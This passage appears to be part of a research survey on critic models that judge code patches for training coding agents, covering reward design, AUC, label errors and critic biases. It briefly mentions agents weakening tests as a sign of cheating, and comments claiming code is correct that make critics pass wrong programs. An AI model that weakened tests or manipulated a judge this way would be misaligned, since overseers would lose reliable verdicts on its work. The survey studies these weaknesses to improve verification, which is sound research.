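The labels can be less strict than an ordinary test verdict. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) discarded every test longer than 200 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) and kept at most 30 tests per problem. This cut the average test input from 96,208 characters to 40, and inputs that short rarely expose a slow program. They also labelled a program correct if it passed more than 80% of the tests, because correct programs sometimes timed out on long-running tests. A program that fails 5 of 30 tests therefore counts as correct, and the dead-end grid program that Li and colleagues describe would too, since it passed 84% of its tests.

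*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) was stricter, keeping a contest problem only if its tests accepted more than 90% of known correct solutions and rejected more than 90% of known wrong ones. J was therefore above 0.8 on those solutions. SWE-Gym is a common source of labels for repository work, but later audits found flaky and unfair tests in it.

### Spreading one result over many tokens

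A program can be tested only once it is finished, and a failed test does not show which part caused the failure. In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model as a critic to help with this. The critic read a task description and a program and predicted whether the program would fail to compile, crash, fail a test, or pass all the tests. They trained it on programs sampled from the policy, which they labelled by running them, and on reference solutions, which they counted as passing.

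Tests still set the reward, which was −1 for a compile error, −0.6 for a crash, −0.3 for a failed test and +1 for a full pass. From this, Le and colleagues subtracted the reward of a baseline program, the one the policy writes when it always picks the most probable next token. The critic then divided the difference among the tokens. To predict a program's outcome, it pools its internal representations of all the tokens and applies a final prediction layer. Le and colleagues applied the same layer to each token's representation separately and took the probability it gave to the outcome that had actually occurred:

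token weight = (program's reward − baseline's reward) × critic's probability of the actual outcome at that token

Suppose the program crashes and the baseline only fails a test. The difference in reward is −0.6 − (−0.3) = −0.3. If the critic gives a crash a probability of 0.9 at one token and 0.1 at another, the tokens get weights of −0.27 and −0.03. Training then lowers the probability of the first token much more strongly.

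Nobody labelled individual tokens, so these probabilities are only an indirect guide to where the error lies. Using them to weight tokens still improved results on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems. A policy with 770 million parameters solved 2.20% of the test problems at the first attempt, compared with 1.62% when every token got the same weight. Lowering the weight steadily from the first token to the last gave 1.64%, so unequal weighting alone does not explain the gain.

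Le and colleagues trained CodeRL's critic to predict whether finished programs work, but while training the policy they used it to assign credit within programs that had already been tested. They used a separate pass-or-fail critic when the policy was answering new problems. For programs that passed the example tests in the task description, this second critic selected the most promising opening section, and the policy rewrote the rest.

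### Turning a yes or no into a score

In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), Pan, Wang and colleagues had a critic decide on its own whether an agent had solved a task. SWE-Gym is a set of 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects, each with a working environment and tests. The critic reads the issue, the agent's commands with their output, and the resulting patch, then answers YES or NO. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,318 successful and 1,318 failed sessions, labelled by SWE-Gym's tests. They trained it to make the right answer the most probable next token.

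The probabilities behind the answer give a finer score than the answer itself. If l_yes and l_no are the log-probabilities of the two answers, then

score = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

With l_yes = −0.2 and l_no = −1.8, the model gives YES a probability of about 0.82 and NO about 0.17, with the remainder on other tokens. Dividing 0.82 by the sum of the two probabilities gives a score of 0.83.

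A threshold turns the score into a verdict. This patch passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.9. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, as adding tests to a suite does, but a designer can move a threshold in either direction with no extra work.

Both error rates depend on the threshold, so researchers often report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A critic with a high AUC can still give poor verdicts if its threshold is in the wrong place.

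The score can also overstate the chance that a patch is correct, because half of the training sessions were successes, whereas the agent solved only 20.6% of the benchmark tasks at its first attempt. If a score of 0.83 were exactly right for an even mix of successes and failures, the same evidence would imply a chance of about 56% when only 20.6% of patches are correct.

Pan and colleagues used the score for ranking, which needs no threshold. The agent made 16 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, and the critic chose one. The chosen patch was correct on 32.0% of tasks, and at least one of the 16 was correct on 42.8%. When at least one patch was correct, the critic therefore chose a correct one about three-quarters of the time.

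A critic trained only on sessions by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet levelled off at about 22%. Adding sessions by the agent it would later judge raised this to about 27% with eight attempts per task. A critic apparently needs training on the kinds of mistakes made by the agent it judges, and those change as the agent improves.

### Critics that reason before they judge

The SWE-Gym critic gives its verdict immediately, without first tracing what the program does. Other critics write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Tests can label only the verdict, not the reasoning, so reinforcement learning fits well. The critic writes several judgments of the same program, and training reinforces those that end in the correct verdict. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the same method used to train the policy.

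Ruan and colleagues applied this to a model that also writes programs. Given a problem and a candidate solution, the model reasons and then answers True or False, earning 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. They converted 20% of the training problems into judging exercises and left the rest as programming exercises. After this mixed training, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 59.0% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, compared with 56.6% after training on programming alone. This may slightly overstate the gain, because they used LiveCodeBench to choose the best checkpoint. Across all their benchmarks, the model averaged 47.2 after mixed training and 45.7 after training on programming alone. It averaged 44.5 after training on judging alone, about the same as with no extra training.

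The model learned to write better programs, but its verdicts were of little use for choosing among them. Ruan and colleagues had it write 10 solutions per problem and judge each one 64 times, but picking the solution with the most True verdicts brought no improvement. They suggest that practice at judging helps the model check its work while it is still reasoning, and that a finished program without that reasoning doesn't give it enough information to judge well.

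In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic, CTRL, that writes an analysis of a program, suggestions for improving it, and a verdict. A second model, which stays fixed, revises the program using the critique, and the critic receives a reward of 1 if the revision passes the tests. A critique can therefore be rewarded even if its verdict is wrong.

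The training has two stages. In the first, the model writes critiques using the test results, then learns to produce the same critiques without them. The second stage uses reinforcement learning, with rewards based on whether the revisions succeed. The table shows the critic's results through both stages on CodeContests, a set of contest problems. F1 combines precision and recall, and is averaged here over the passing and failing programs.

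| Critic | Solved after one revision | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken | Average F1 of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 61.2 |
| After stage one | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 68.6 |
| After stage two | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 69.1 |

The second model solved 7.9% of problems without any critique and 15.2% with three rounds of critique and revision. Almost all the improvement in the critic's verdicts came from stage one, where it learned from test results directly. Reinforcement learning made the critic's advice much more useful but hardly changed its verdicts.

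All this training is expensive, and Aletheia measures which parts are worth paying for. Venkatkrishna and colleagues gave each critic a problem and two to five programs, exactly one of which passed all its tests, and asked it to name that program. Guessing succeeds 32% of the time. The full recipe used GRPO with up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning, and they compared it with three cheaper versions:

- Without long reasoning, the critic started from a model that had not been trained to reason at length, and wrote at most 4,096 tokens.
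- Without negative examples, it learned only from its own correct answers. The lists still contained wrong programs.
- Without on-policy data, it learned from a fixed set of better and worse answers prepared in advance, instead of answers written by its current version.

| Training recipe | Correct choices, 1.5 billion parameters | Correct choices, 14 billion parameters | Cost per training step, 14 billion parameters |
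|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 44.4% | 80.5% | $36.99 |
| Without long reasoning | 35.4% | 54.3% | $9.46 |
| Without negative examples | 32.3% | about 68% | $12.91 |
| Without on-policy data | 21.1% | 73.9% | $7.09 |

The best way to save money on training depends on the critic's size. The small critic needed on-policy data most. Without it, accuracy fell below chance, largely because only 43% of its responses contained a readable answer. Leaving out on-policy data lowered the large critic's accuracy by less than 7 points and cut its training cost to about a fifth. Long reasoning added 9 points to the small critic's accuracy and 26 to the large one's. About two thirds of those 26 points came from raising the token limit, since a reasoning model of the same size reached 62.7% with only 4,096 tokens. Negative examples added 12 or 13 points on average at every size. Venkatkrishna and colleagues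 could not afford to repeat the runs with different random seeds, but most of these differences are too large for that to matter much.

Wrong programs that were nearly correct remained hard to judge. When the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests, the large critic's accuracy fell to 66.8%, and on-policy training gave no advantage.

In a more practical trial, 21 critics each chose one of 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. Random choice was correct 15.6% of the time, and a perfect judge would have been correct 26.2%. The critics ranged from 16.6% to 24.8%, so the best one achieved nearly nine tenths of the possible gain over random choice. But picking the best program from a list is easier than judging whether a single program is correct. During training, every rollout for a task may be wrong, and a critic that only picks the best would still pick one.

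### Critics that inspect the repository

Unlike a contest program, a patch is not complete in itself, so judging it may require checking whether the failing code ever calls the changed function or whether another module relies on the old behaviour. Most critics for repository work, including the 30-billion-parameter SWE-RM, score a patch from a fixed prompt without opening the project's files.

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, built a critic that does open them. It receives the issue, the candidate patch and a reference patch, and works in three steps:

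1. It writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else it could break.
2. For each question, a separate agent searches the repository with read-only commands and returns a short answer with evidence.
3. The critic reads the answers and outputs a 1 or a 0. The probabilities of these two tokens give a score by the same formula as in SWE-Gym.

To produce training data, a larger model, GLM-5, followed the same steps on patches with known test results. Zeng and colleagues kept only the examples in which its verdict matched the tests, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate these examples, which cover about 3,700 issues. This filter removes careless judgments, but it also removes every case in which GLM-5 correctly identified a fault that the tests had missed.

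In one case, an agent fixed the colour of a text label in the plotting library matplotlib. The patch passed the tests, but its code was quite different from the reference. The critic released with DeepSWE, which does not inspect the repository, scored it 0.035. Dockerless confirmed that the fix reached both axes of the plot and scored it 0.996.

On 500 sessions from SWE-bench Verified, Dockerless reached an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for the DeepSWE critic and 0.76 for GPT-5.4 prompted as a judge. Inspecting the repository explains only a small part of this lead. Dockerless still reached 0.78 with no questions, and it did no better with eight questions than with four. The training examples and the reference patch probably contribute more. Because the critic needs a reference patch, it is useful only for tasks that somebody has already solved.

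*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to score patches without using a reference patch or training a critic. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes a checklist for the task before seeing any candidate patch. The items cover the extent of the edits, the requirements of the issue, signs of cheating such as weakened tests, and expected behaviour at run time. Each has a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have). GPT-5 then reads a patch and marks each item 1 or 0, and the score is the weighted share of items satisfied.

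Raghavendra and colleagues counted a score of 0.7 or more as acceptance when they compared the checklists with tests. This rule is much more forgiving than a test suite, where a patch that fails one test gets a 0. On a checklist with a total weight of 32, a patch that fails one must-have item still scores 29/32, or 0.91.

The checklists ranked patches well. When Qwen3-Coder made 16 attempts per task, the top-scoring patch was correct on 54.2% of tasks, compared with 39.6% for a random choice and 65.6% for a perfect one. The figure was 49.0% when the same agent wrote tests instead of a checklist. Generated tests are more fragile than written criteria because they must run properly and also distinguish good patches from bad ones.

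The checklists may be right in some cases where they disagree with the benchmark's tests. GPT-5 reviewed cases from 100 tasks in which a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist. It rated 54% of the failed checklist items as useful, often because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case, and most of the rest as redundant or too specific. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, though with a lower reasoning setting, so a human review would be more convincing.

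### Learning from code that developers kept

Tests are scarce in everyday work with coding agents, where a user's goal may change during a session. OpenHands, which develops an open-source platform for such agents, trained a critic on records of this work. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 38,241 conversations into 151,837 segments. Each segment runs from a user's request to the point where the agent declares the work finished.

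They used two signs of success. One was whether the developers merged the pull request, the proposed change containing the agent's code. The other was code survival, the share of the segment's added and modified lines that remained in the final merged version. Both signs have their own errors, because several conversations can contribute to one pull request and users may repair an agent's code before merging it. Survival was known for only 4% of segments, and merging for 6%.

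To learn from the other segments, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model label each one for 24 features, such as misunderstanding the user, skipping tests, or being asked by the user to undo the work. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the features of every segment, and also its success where that was known. The best version counted a segment as a success only if all its code survived.

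This critic predicted survival with an AUC of 0.69. One trained only on SWE-Gym sessions scored 0.45, slightly worse than chance, so passing tests appears to be quite different from producing code that developers keep. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) also presents survival as a better training signal than merging, with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.58, but those figures measure predictions of two different outcomes. The gap almost disappeared, at 0.65 and 0.64, when Wang and colleagues trained without the 24 features.

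The critic is a weak pass-or-fail judge. On the survival data, its precision was 60% and its recall was 87%, but passing every segment would give a precision of about 54%. The critic therefore passed roughly two thirds of the segments whose code did not fully survive, for a J of about 0.2. On SWE-bench sessions, its precision was 70%, compared with 69% for passing everything, and J was close to 0.

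The critic looked better at ranking attempts. Wang and colleagues took 148 SWE-bench tasks on which some of eight attempts succeeded and others failed. The critic's top choice was correct on 73.8% of them, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. However, four of the eight attempts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5. Choosing among four attempts from the same model gained only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus, while choosing among four from the mixed pool gained about 15 points. Much of the critic's success may therefore come from recognising the stronger model's work.

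The critic's scores can also determine when to stop generating attempts. When the system accepted the first attempt that scored above 0.5, it needed 1.35 attempts on average and gained 17.7 points over a random choice. This result is hard to interpret, because the critic trained only on SWE-Gym gained 12.9 points under the same rule, even though its top choices among eight attempts were worse than random.

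### Cost, sandboxes and accuracy

Zeng and colleagues ran several trained critics on the same SWE-bench Verified sessions, half of which were successful. The last column shows their results, and the column before it shows AUCs that the critics' own developers measured on SWE-bench.

| Critic | What it reads | Time or work per judgment | AUC, developers' test | AUC, shared test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
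| SWE-Gym | Session log and patch | One short answer from a large model | – | 0.61 |
| OpenHands | Session log | About 1 second | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Agentic Rubrics | Issue, patch and checklist | One agent session per task, then grading of each patch | 0.89 | – |
| Dockerless | Issue, patch, reference patch and repository | About 3 minutes | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The two tests used different patches, so the figure of 0.89 does not show that checklists beat Dockerless. On a second shared test, with sessions in several programming languages, Dockerless fell to 0.72 and the SWE-Gym critic to 0.54. A critic can also raise its AUC over many tasks just by recognising which tasks are easy, but this does not help in GRPO, which compares rollouts on the same task.

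None of these critics runs the patch, but most still depend on a sandbox at some stage. The SWE-Gym and OpenHands critics read logs of sessions in which the agent ran commands, possibly including tests, and the output of those commands is evidence about the patch. Logs also contain the agent's account of its work, which can sway a critic, so Raghavendra and colleagues showed their judge only the issue, the checklist and the final patch. The agent that wrote their checklist still used a sandbox, once per task. Dockerless needs only the project's files, so Zeng and colleagues could collect rollouts in a plain Linux system without installing the project's dependencies.

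Dockerless saves engineering work but not computing time. During reinforcement learning, each judgment took longer than running the project's tests would have, but judging accounted for only 7.2% of the total time per rollout because the agent needed an average of 38 minutes to produce a patch.

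## How often critic models misjudge programs

Research on automated code review shows how much errors in tests can distort a critic's measured accuracy. In this kind of review, as in training, a model reads a requirement and a program and decides whether the program meets it.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller open models from the Llama and Mistral families to judge whether programs were correct without running any code. The programs came in pairs, one labelled correct and one labelled buggy, with 164 pairs from HumanEval, 533 from MBPP and 40 from QuixBugs, a collection of short algorithms with known bugs. With the shortest prompt, the models had to answer only YES or NO. With the longest, they had to give the verdict first, then explain any NO, and then write a corrected program.

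The models judged programs more strictly when they had to explain and fix them as well as give a verdict. On average, the share of correct programs they failed rose from 41.9% to 60.7%, while the share of buggy programs they passed fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. Because the first change was larger, Youden's J fell from 0.47 to 0.31. The largest change was GPT-4o's on MBPP, where the share of correct programs it failed rose from 35.9% to 87.9%.

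Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for failing a correct program. In 48% of them, the alleged fault was a logic error, often with no example of an input on which the program would go wrong. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the task did not contain, 13% on a supposed boundary error, and 12% on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

### The re-test with current models

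Eight months later, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment with six models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the Flash versions of DeepSeek V4.1, Qwen 3.8, MiMo V2.6 and GLM 5.3. Farrag reused the original programs and prompts but corrected the labels in two stages.

| Models and labels | Correct programs failed, verdict only | Correct programs failed, with explanation and fix |
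|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, disputed labels also checked against the requirement | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The drop from the first row to the second reflects both newer models and changed settings, whose effects Farrag could not separate. The later drops come mainly from better labels, although the third row also adds Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. With the final labels, the critics passed 1.0% of the buggy programs when giving only a verdict (J = 0.95) and 0.8% when explaining and fixing (J = 0.93). Asking for an explanation and a fix still made the critics stricter, but by about 2 percentage points instead of 19.

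### Faults in the labels

Jin and Chen's released code includes a step that is meant to confirm each label by running the program against its tests. For MBPP, this step detects only programs that fail to load, because each test puts its three assertions in a function that is never called. All 533 programs labelled correct therefore pass, as do 252 of those labelled buggy. When Farrag ran the assertions, 26 of the 533 failed, as did every program labelled buggy.

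The 533 MBPP pairs also contain many duplicates, with only 91 different programs labeled correct. Eight of these fail stronger tests and appear in 46 pairs, so a critic that rightly rejects them gets 46 false negatives. Of the 528 different buggy versions, 277 do not compile, mostly because of bad indentation. The prompts tell the model to ignore indentation errors, but in 28 cases fixing the indentation produces an apparently correct program, so a critic that follows the instruction gets a false positive.

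Farrag first checked the labels with the strongest public tests, including HumanEval+. This left 424 programs labelled correct and 612 labelled buggy, but even these tests missed defects. One MBPP task is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. The program labelled correct returns 6 for an input of 7, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7.

Farrag then took every program that was labelled correct but that a critic had failed under the long prompt, and looked for valid inputs that would break it. This search confirmed defects in 39 programs, and a critic had already named the defect in 29 of them. Together with other checks, it found 79 defective programs among the 424.

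Wrong labels distort the results of good critics most. If 5% of the programs labelled correct are actually wrong, a perfect critic appears to have a false-negative rate of 5%, while a critic that passes everything appears to have a rate of zero. A few bad labels matter little when critics fail half of all correct programs, but when the true false-negative rate is about 4%, they can account for most of the measured errors, and correcting the labels may reverse a ranking of good critics.

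The final false-positive rates leave out the 79 defective programs, but Farrag's figures allow an estimate for them. Subtracting the fail verdicts on sound programs from the total leaves about 190 fail verdicts on defective ones with the short prompt and 280 with the long one, out of 474 verdicts for each prompt. The critics therefore missed about 60% of these defects when giving only a verdict and about 40% when explaining and fixing. Some of the misses are excusable, since 29 of the 79 programs fail only at a numeric limit. The true miss rate could also be higher, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a critic had rejected. The 1% rate applies only to the bugs that came with the benchmarks, not to subtler ones. More than half of the apparent increase in false positives from asking for explanations was better detection of real defects.

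Farrag also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, which failed 3.8% of the 424 programs under the long prompt, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The lower rate does not show that Opus is more accurate. Opus failed only 16 programs in total, so it passed at least 63 of the 79 programs with known defects.

### One hundred submissions, ten of them buggy

Farrag applies the final error rates to a hypothetical set of 100 programs, 10 of which are buggy. A critic with a false-negative rate of 3.7% would wrongly fail 3.3 of the 90 correct programs, and one with a rate of 5.9% would wrongly fail 5.3.

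| Per 100 submissions | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs failed | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Buggy programs failed | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Share of fail verdicts that are wrong | 25% | 35% |
| Fixes that pass the tests | – | 9.2 |

Even with error rates this low, a quarter to a third of the fail verdicts are wrong, because there are nine times as many correct programs as buggy ones. For a developer, the longer prompt produces two more false alarms but also nine working repairs. The fixes still need checking, because when a critic wrongly failed a correct program, 28.9% of the proposed fixes broke the program or did not run. In training, where only the verdict counts, the short prompt is slightly better on these numbers.

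A policy facing hard tasks might produce the opposite mix, with 10 correct programs and 90 wrong ones. At the same error rates, the verdict-only critic would pass 9.6 correct programs and 0.9 wrong ones, so 91% of its passes would be right. If all the wrong programs were as hard to catch as Farrag's 79 defective ones, the critic would pass about 53 of them, and 15% of its passes would be right. A real policy's mistakes probably fall between these extremes. The false-positive rate on subtle mistakes therefore matters much more for training than the 1% measured on the benchmarks' own bugs.

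Jin and Chen proposed a filter that runs both the original program and the critic's fix, and reverses the fail verdict if the two behave alike or only the fix breaks. In their experiment, it cut the average false-negative rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%. The filter had less effect in Farrag's experiment, where it reversed 62 of 195 fail verdicts on Python programs that the first audit had accepted as correct. When the program and the fix gave different outputs on a valid input, the fix's output was usually the one that met the requirement, so many of the remaining fail verdicts were justified.

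Farrag also let OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, execute code while it judged 300 HumanEval programs. The agent passed none of the 157 buggy ones but failed 26 of the 143 labelled correct (18.2%). It ran commands in 171 sessions, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and tested only the fix, which provides no evidence that the original program was wrong.

### Twelve models on hardware code

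*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured both error rates on Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. It has 114 pairs of modules, each a correct and a buggy version of the same design. Of the buggy modules, 97 contain real mistakes by language models, and engineers wrote the other 17. Twelve models judged each module separately, without simulating it. They failed between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, and 11 of the 12 passed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. The table shows five of the models.

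| Critic | Correct modules failed | Buggy modules passed | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% | 0.32 |

Critic models failed correct modules for reasons similar to those Jin and Chen found. The models misapplied Verilog's rules, invented requirements about timing or resets, and marked legal constructs from a newer version of the language as errors.

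Label errors affected this benchmark too, but in the opposite direction. In 6 of the original 120 pairs, the "buggy" module behaved like the correct one and failed its test only because of a simulator quirk. These six modules accounted for half the apparent false positives until Mahmud removed them.

Mahmud also tested whether artificial bugs are a fair substitute for real ones. On 42 designs, the models passed 28 of 504 modules with real bugs (5.6%), but only 9 of 504 in which a program had changed a single operator or value (1.8%). A changed operator may be easier to spot than a language model's mistake, because language models write code that looks right even when it is wrong. Tests on artificial bugs will therefore underestimate how often critics pass faulty code.

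Critics were more accurate when they gave their reasoning before the verdict. By default, the models gave the verdict first and the reason afterwards, as in Jin and Chen's prompts. Mahmud tested three weaker critics, varying the order separately from an instruction to trace the logic step by step. Moving the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average, while adding the instruction but keeping the verdict first lowered it by 1 point. With both changes, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct modules.

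In Jin and Chen's prompts, the explanation came after the verdict and so could not change it. Their finding therefore does not mean that reasoning makes critics worse. When Mahmud took the majority of five verdicts from the same model, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, because the five verdicts agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules.

### Comments, variable names and authorship

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that do not affect how a program runs can change a critic's verdict. They took human-written solutions, half of them correct, to beginner contest problems in five programming languages and removed all comments. They then made one change at a time, such as adding a comment or renaming the variables. The table shows how GPT-4o judged the Python programs.

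| Change to the program | Correct programs failed | Wrong programs passed | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 36.9% | 0.48 |
| Comment stating that the code is correct | 7.8% | 49.0% | 0.43 |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 12.7% | 44.6% | 0.43 |
| Comment suggesting that the author is a beginner | 20.4% | 29.0% | 0.51 |
| Comments describing a different task | 39.5% | 17.5% | 0.43 |
| One unused function | 22.3% | 32.8% | 0.45 |

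The changes make GPT-4o more lenient or stricter, much as a different threshold would. The two error rates shift a great deal in opposite directions, but J hardly moves, so GPT-4o separates correct programs from wrong ones about as well as before. Every model tested passed a larger share of programs when a comment claimed the code was correct.

Padding programs with unused code can have a similar effect. When each program contained eight unused functions, Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 53% of the wrong Python programs, up from 36.5%. Asking Gemini to write test cases before judging reduced the shifts somewhat, but its average accuracy on unchanged programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

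The other models in the study were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3.1, all several generations old. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) partly updates the result, reporting that hints in the prompt about authority, position or length still skewed the verdicts of two small Qwen models and of GPT-based judges. Neither study covers models like those in Farrag's re-test, so the size of these effects in current critics is uncertain.

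*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of eight models, all now old, on human-written and machine-written code. The functions came from CoderEval, a benchmark on which many solutions depend on other code. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, passed 50% of the wrong Java methods and failed 28% of the correct ones.

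All eight models underrated human-written code and, on average, overrated code from every language model. However, Crupi and colleagues kept only human solutions that pass their tests, so a critic could underrate those but never overrate them, which weakens the comparison. Comparing only correct code is fairer. GPT-4-turbo wrongly rejected 47% of the human-written Java methods, compared with 28% of all correct Java methods. Difficulty may explain part of that gap, because every task has a human solution, but only tasks that some model could solve have correct machine-written ones.

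The same model's verdicts also changed after edits that did not affect the code's behaviour. Crupi and colleagues took correct functions that GPT-4-turbo had passed and made such edits, for instance turning a "for" loop into an equivalent "while" loop. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones.

### Repository patches and stronger writers

Farrag's programs are short functions with written requirements, and Mahmud's modules have between 6 and 134 lines. Patches to real projects appear to be harder to judge. As a rough comparison, GPT-5.4's verdicts on Mahmud's modules correspond to an AUC of 0.84, counting ties as half. Zeng and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.76 for the same model on SWE-bench Verified patches, even though they used graded scores, which can separate candidates more finely.

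*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a test with patches from stronger models. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three patches, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Its choices were correct on 78.2% of tasks, compared with 76.1% for random choice and 84.4% for perfect choice, so it achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement over random choice. The checklists of Raghavendra and colleagues achieved more than half with patches from Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, although the critics were also different.

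Critics also fail acceptable patches. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) tested six critics on patches from GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5, using the official tests to label each patch. According to Farrag's summary, five of the critics failed fewer acceptable patches after seeing the test results, and two then judged every patch correctly. The improvement is unsurprising because the same tests had set the labels, but it means that those five critics had failed acceptable patches when they couldn't see the results.

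The clearest evidence that answers from stronger models are harder to judge comes from a study of tasks other than coding. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Gupta and Joshi cite these false-positive rates in their survey. The study used only problems on which every model that wrote answers had made at least one mistake, so the choice of problems does not explain the gap.

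Their explanation is that weak models make visible errors, such as contradicting themselves, while a strong model that goes wrong early often continues consistently to a plausible answer. This could well apply to code, since a program that handles every case but one can be clear and consistent throughout.

The Java results of Crupi and colleagues fit this pattern. GPT-4-turbo, acting as the critic, overrated its own code and GPT-3.5-turbo's more than that of the six smaller models. Stronger models presumably write fewer wrong programs, which leaves less room for overrating, so GPT-4-turbo was probably more lenient toward their code. However, both GPT models are from the critic's own family, and Crupi and colleagues found that the critic slightly preferred its own work, which may explain some of the leniency. A direct test would have current critics judge wrong programs written by models of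 different strengths, with carefully checked labels.

### Why some critics reject too much and others accept too much

Gupta and Joshi conclude that model-based verifiers tend to accept too many wrong answers, whereas Jin and Chen, Farrag and Mahmud mostly found that they reject too many correct ones. Gupta and Joshi's evidence comes largely from mathematics. In one study they cite, a language model passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of correct ones. They also report an exception, a reward model that passed 2.0% of wrong answers and failed 39.2% of correct ones.

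Whether a model more often passes wrong programs or fails correct ones can depend on the programming language. With the same prompt, GPT-4-turbo passed 50% of wrong Java methods and failed 28% of correct ones, but on Python it passed 35% of wrong functions and failed 54% of correct ones.

How often a critic misjudges programs depends partly on the kind of mistake it has to find. Many buggy programs in the code-review benchmarks have a small, visible fault, so even a careless critic catches most of them, and nearly all its remaining errors are false negatives. When mistakes are subtle or consistent with the rest of the program, a critic that finds nothing wrong tends to pass it.

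The prompt also matters. Jin and Chen told the models to act as senior engineers specialising in code review, and the long prompt asked for a fix if the answer was NO. Such instructions encourage a model to look for faults, and a model that has already answered NO will usually come up with a fault. Models were too lenient in *Beyond Consensus* (2025), where they assessed feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. They were judging comments rather than programs, but the result shows how lenient a model can be with text that sounds reasonable.

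Critics are more likely to reject answers to harder problems, at least in mathematics. Zhou and colleagues found that a critic often solves the problem itself and compares the answers, so it rejects a correct answer when its own solution is wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false negatives contained such a mistake. A critic could likewise reject a correct program because it misunderstands difficult code. In samples of wrong verdicts on code, Crupi and colleagues found that 19% of the false negatives came from misunderstanding a statement and another 33% from describing faults that were not there.

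Missing context can cause both false positives and false negatives. In the same samples, 32% of the false positives occurred because the critic had no information that a correct solution needed some other part of the project. In some false negatives, the critic flagged a function as a problem only because its definition was not visible.

Moving the confidence threshold could correct a critic's bias toward passing or failing programs, but only if its confidence varies from one program to the next. In Mahmud's test, Gemma 4 31B reported full confidence in 224 of its 228 verdicts, although it marked 38.6% of the correct modules as failing.

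## How a pass-or-fail verdict changes the model being trained

A verdict can be useful without training, as when a critic picks the best of 16 patches. The model that wrote the patches does not change, so the next task needs another 16 attempts. Training on verdicts is meant to improve the model itself, so that a single attempt succeeds more often.

The simplest way to train on verdicts is filtered fine-tuning, also known as rejection sampling fine-tuning. A model writes several rollouts per task, the verifier removes those that fail, and the model being trained learns to imitate the rest token by token. *CodeScout* (2026) lists SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith among the projects that trained software agents this way, usually on rollouts from a stronger model.

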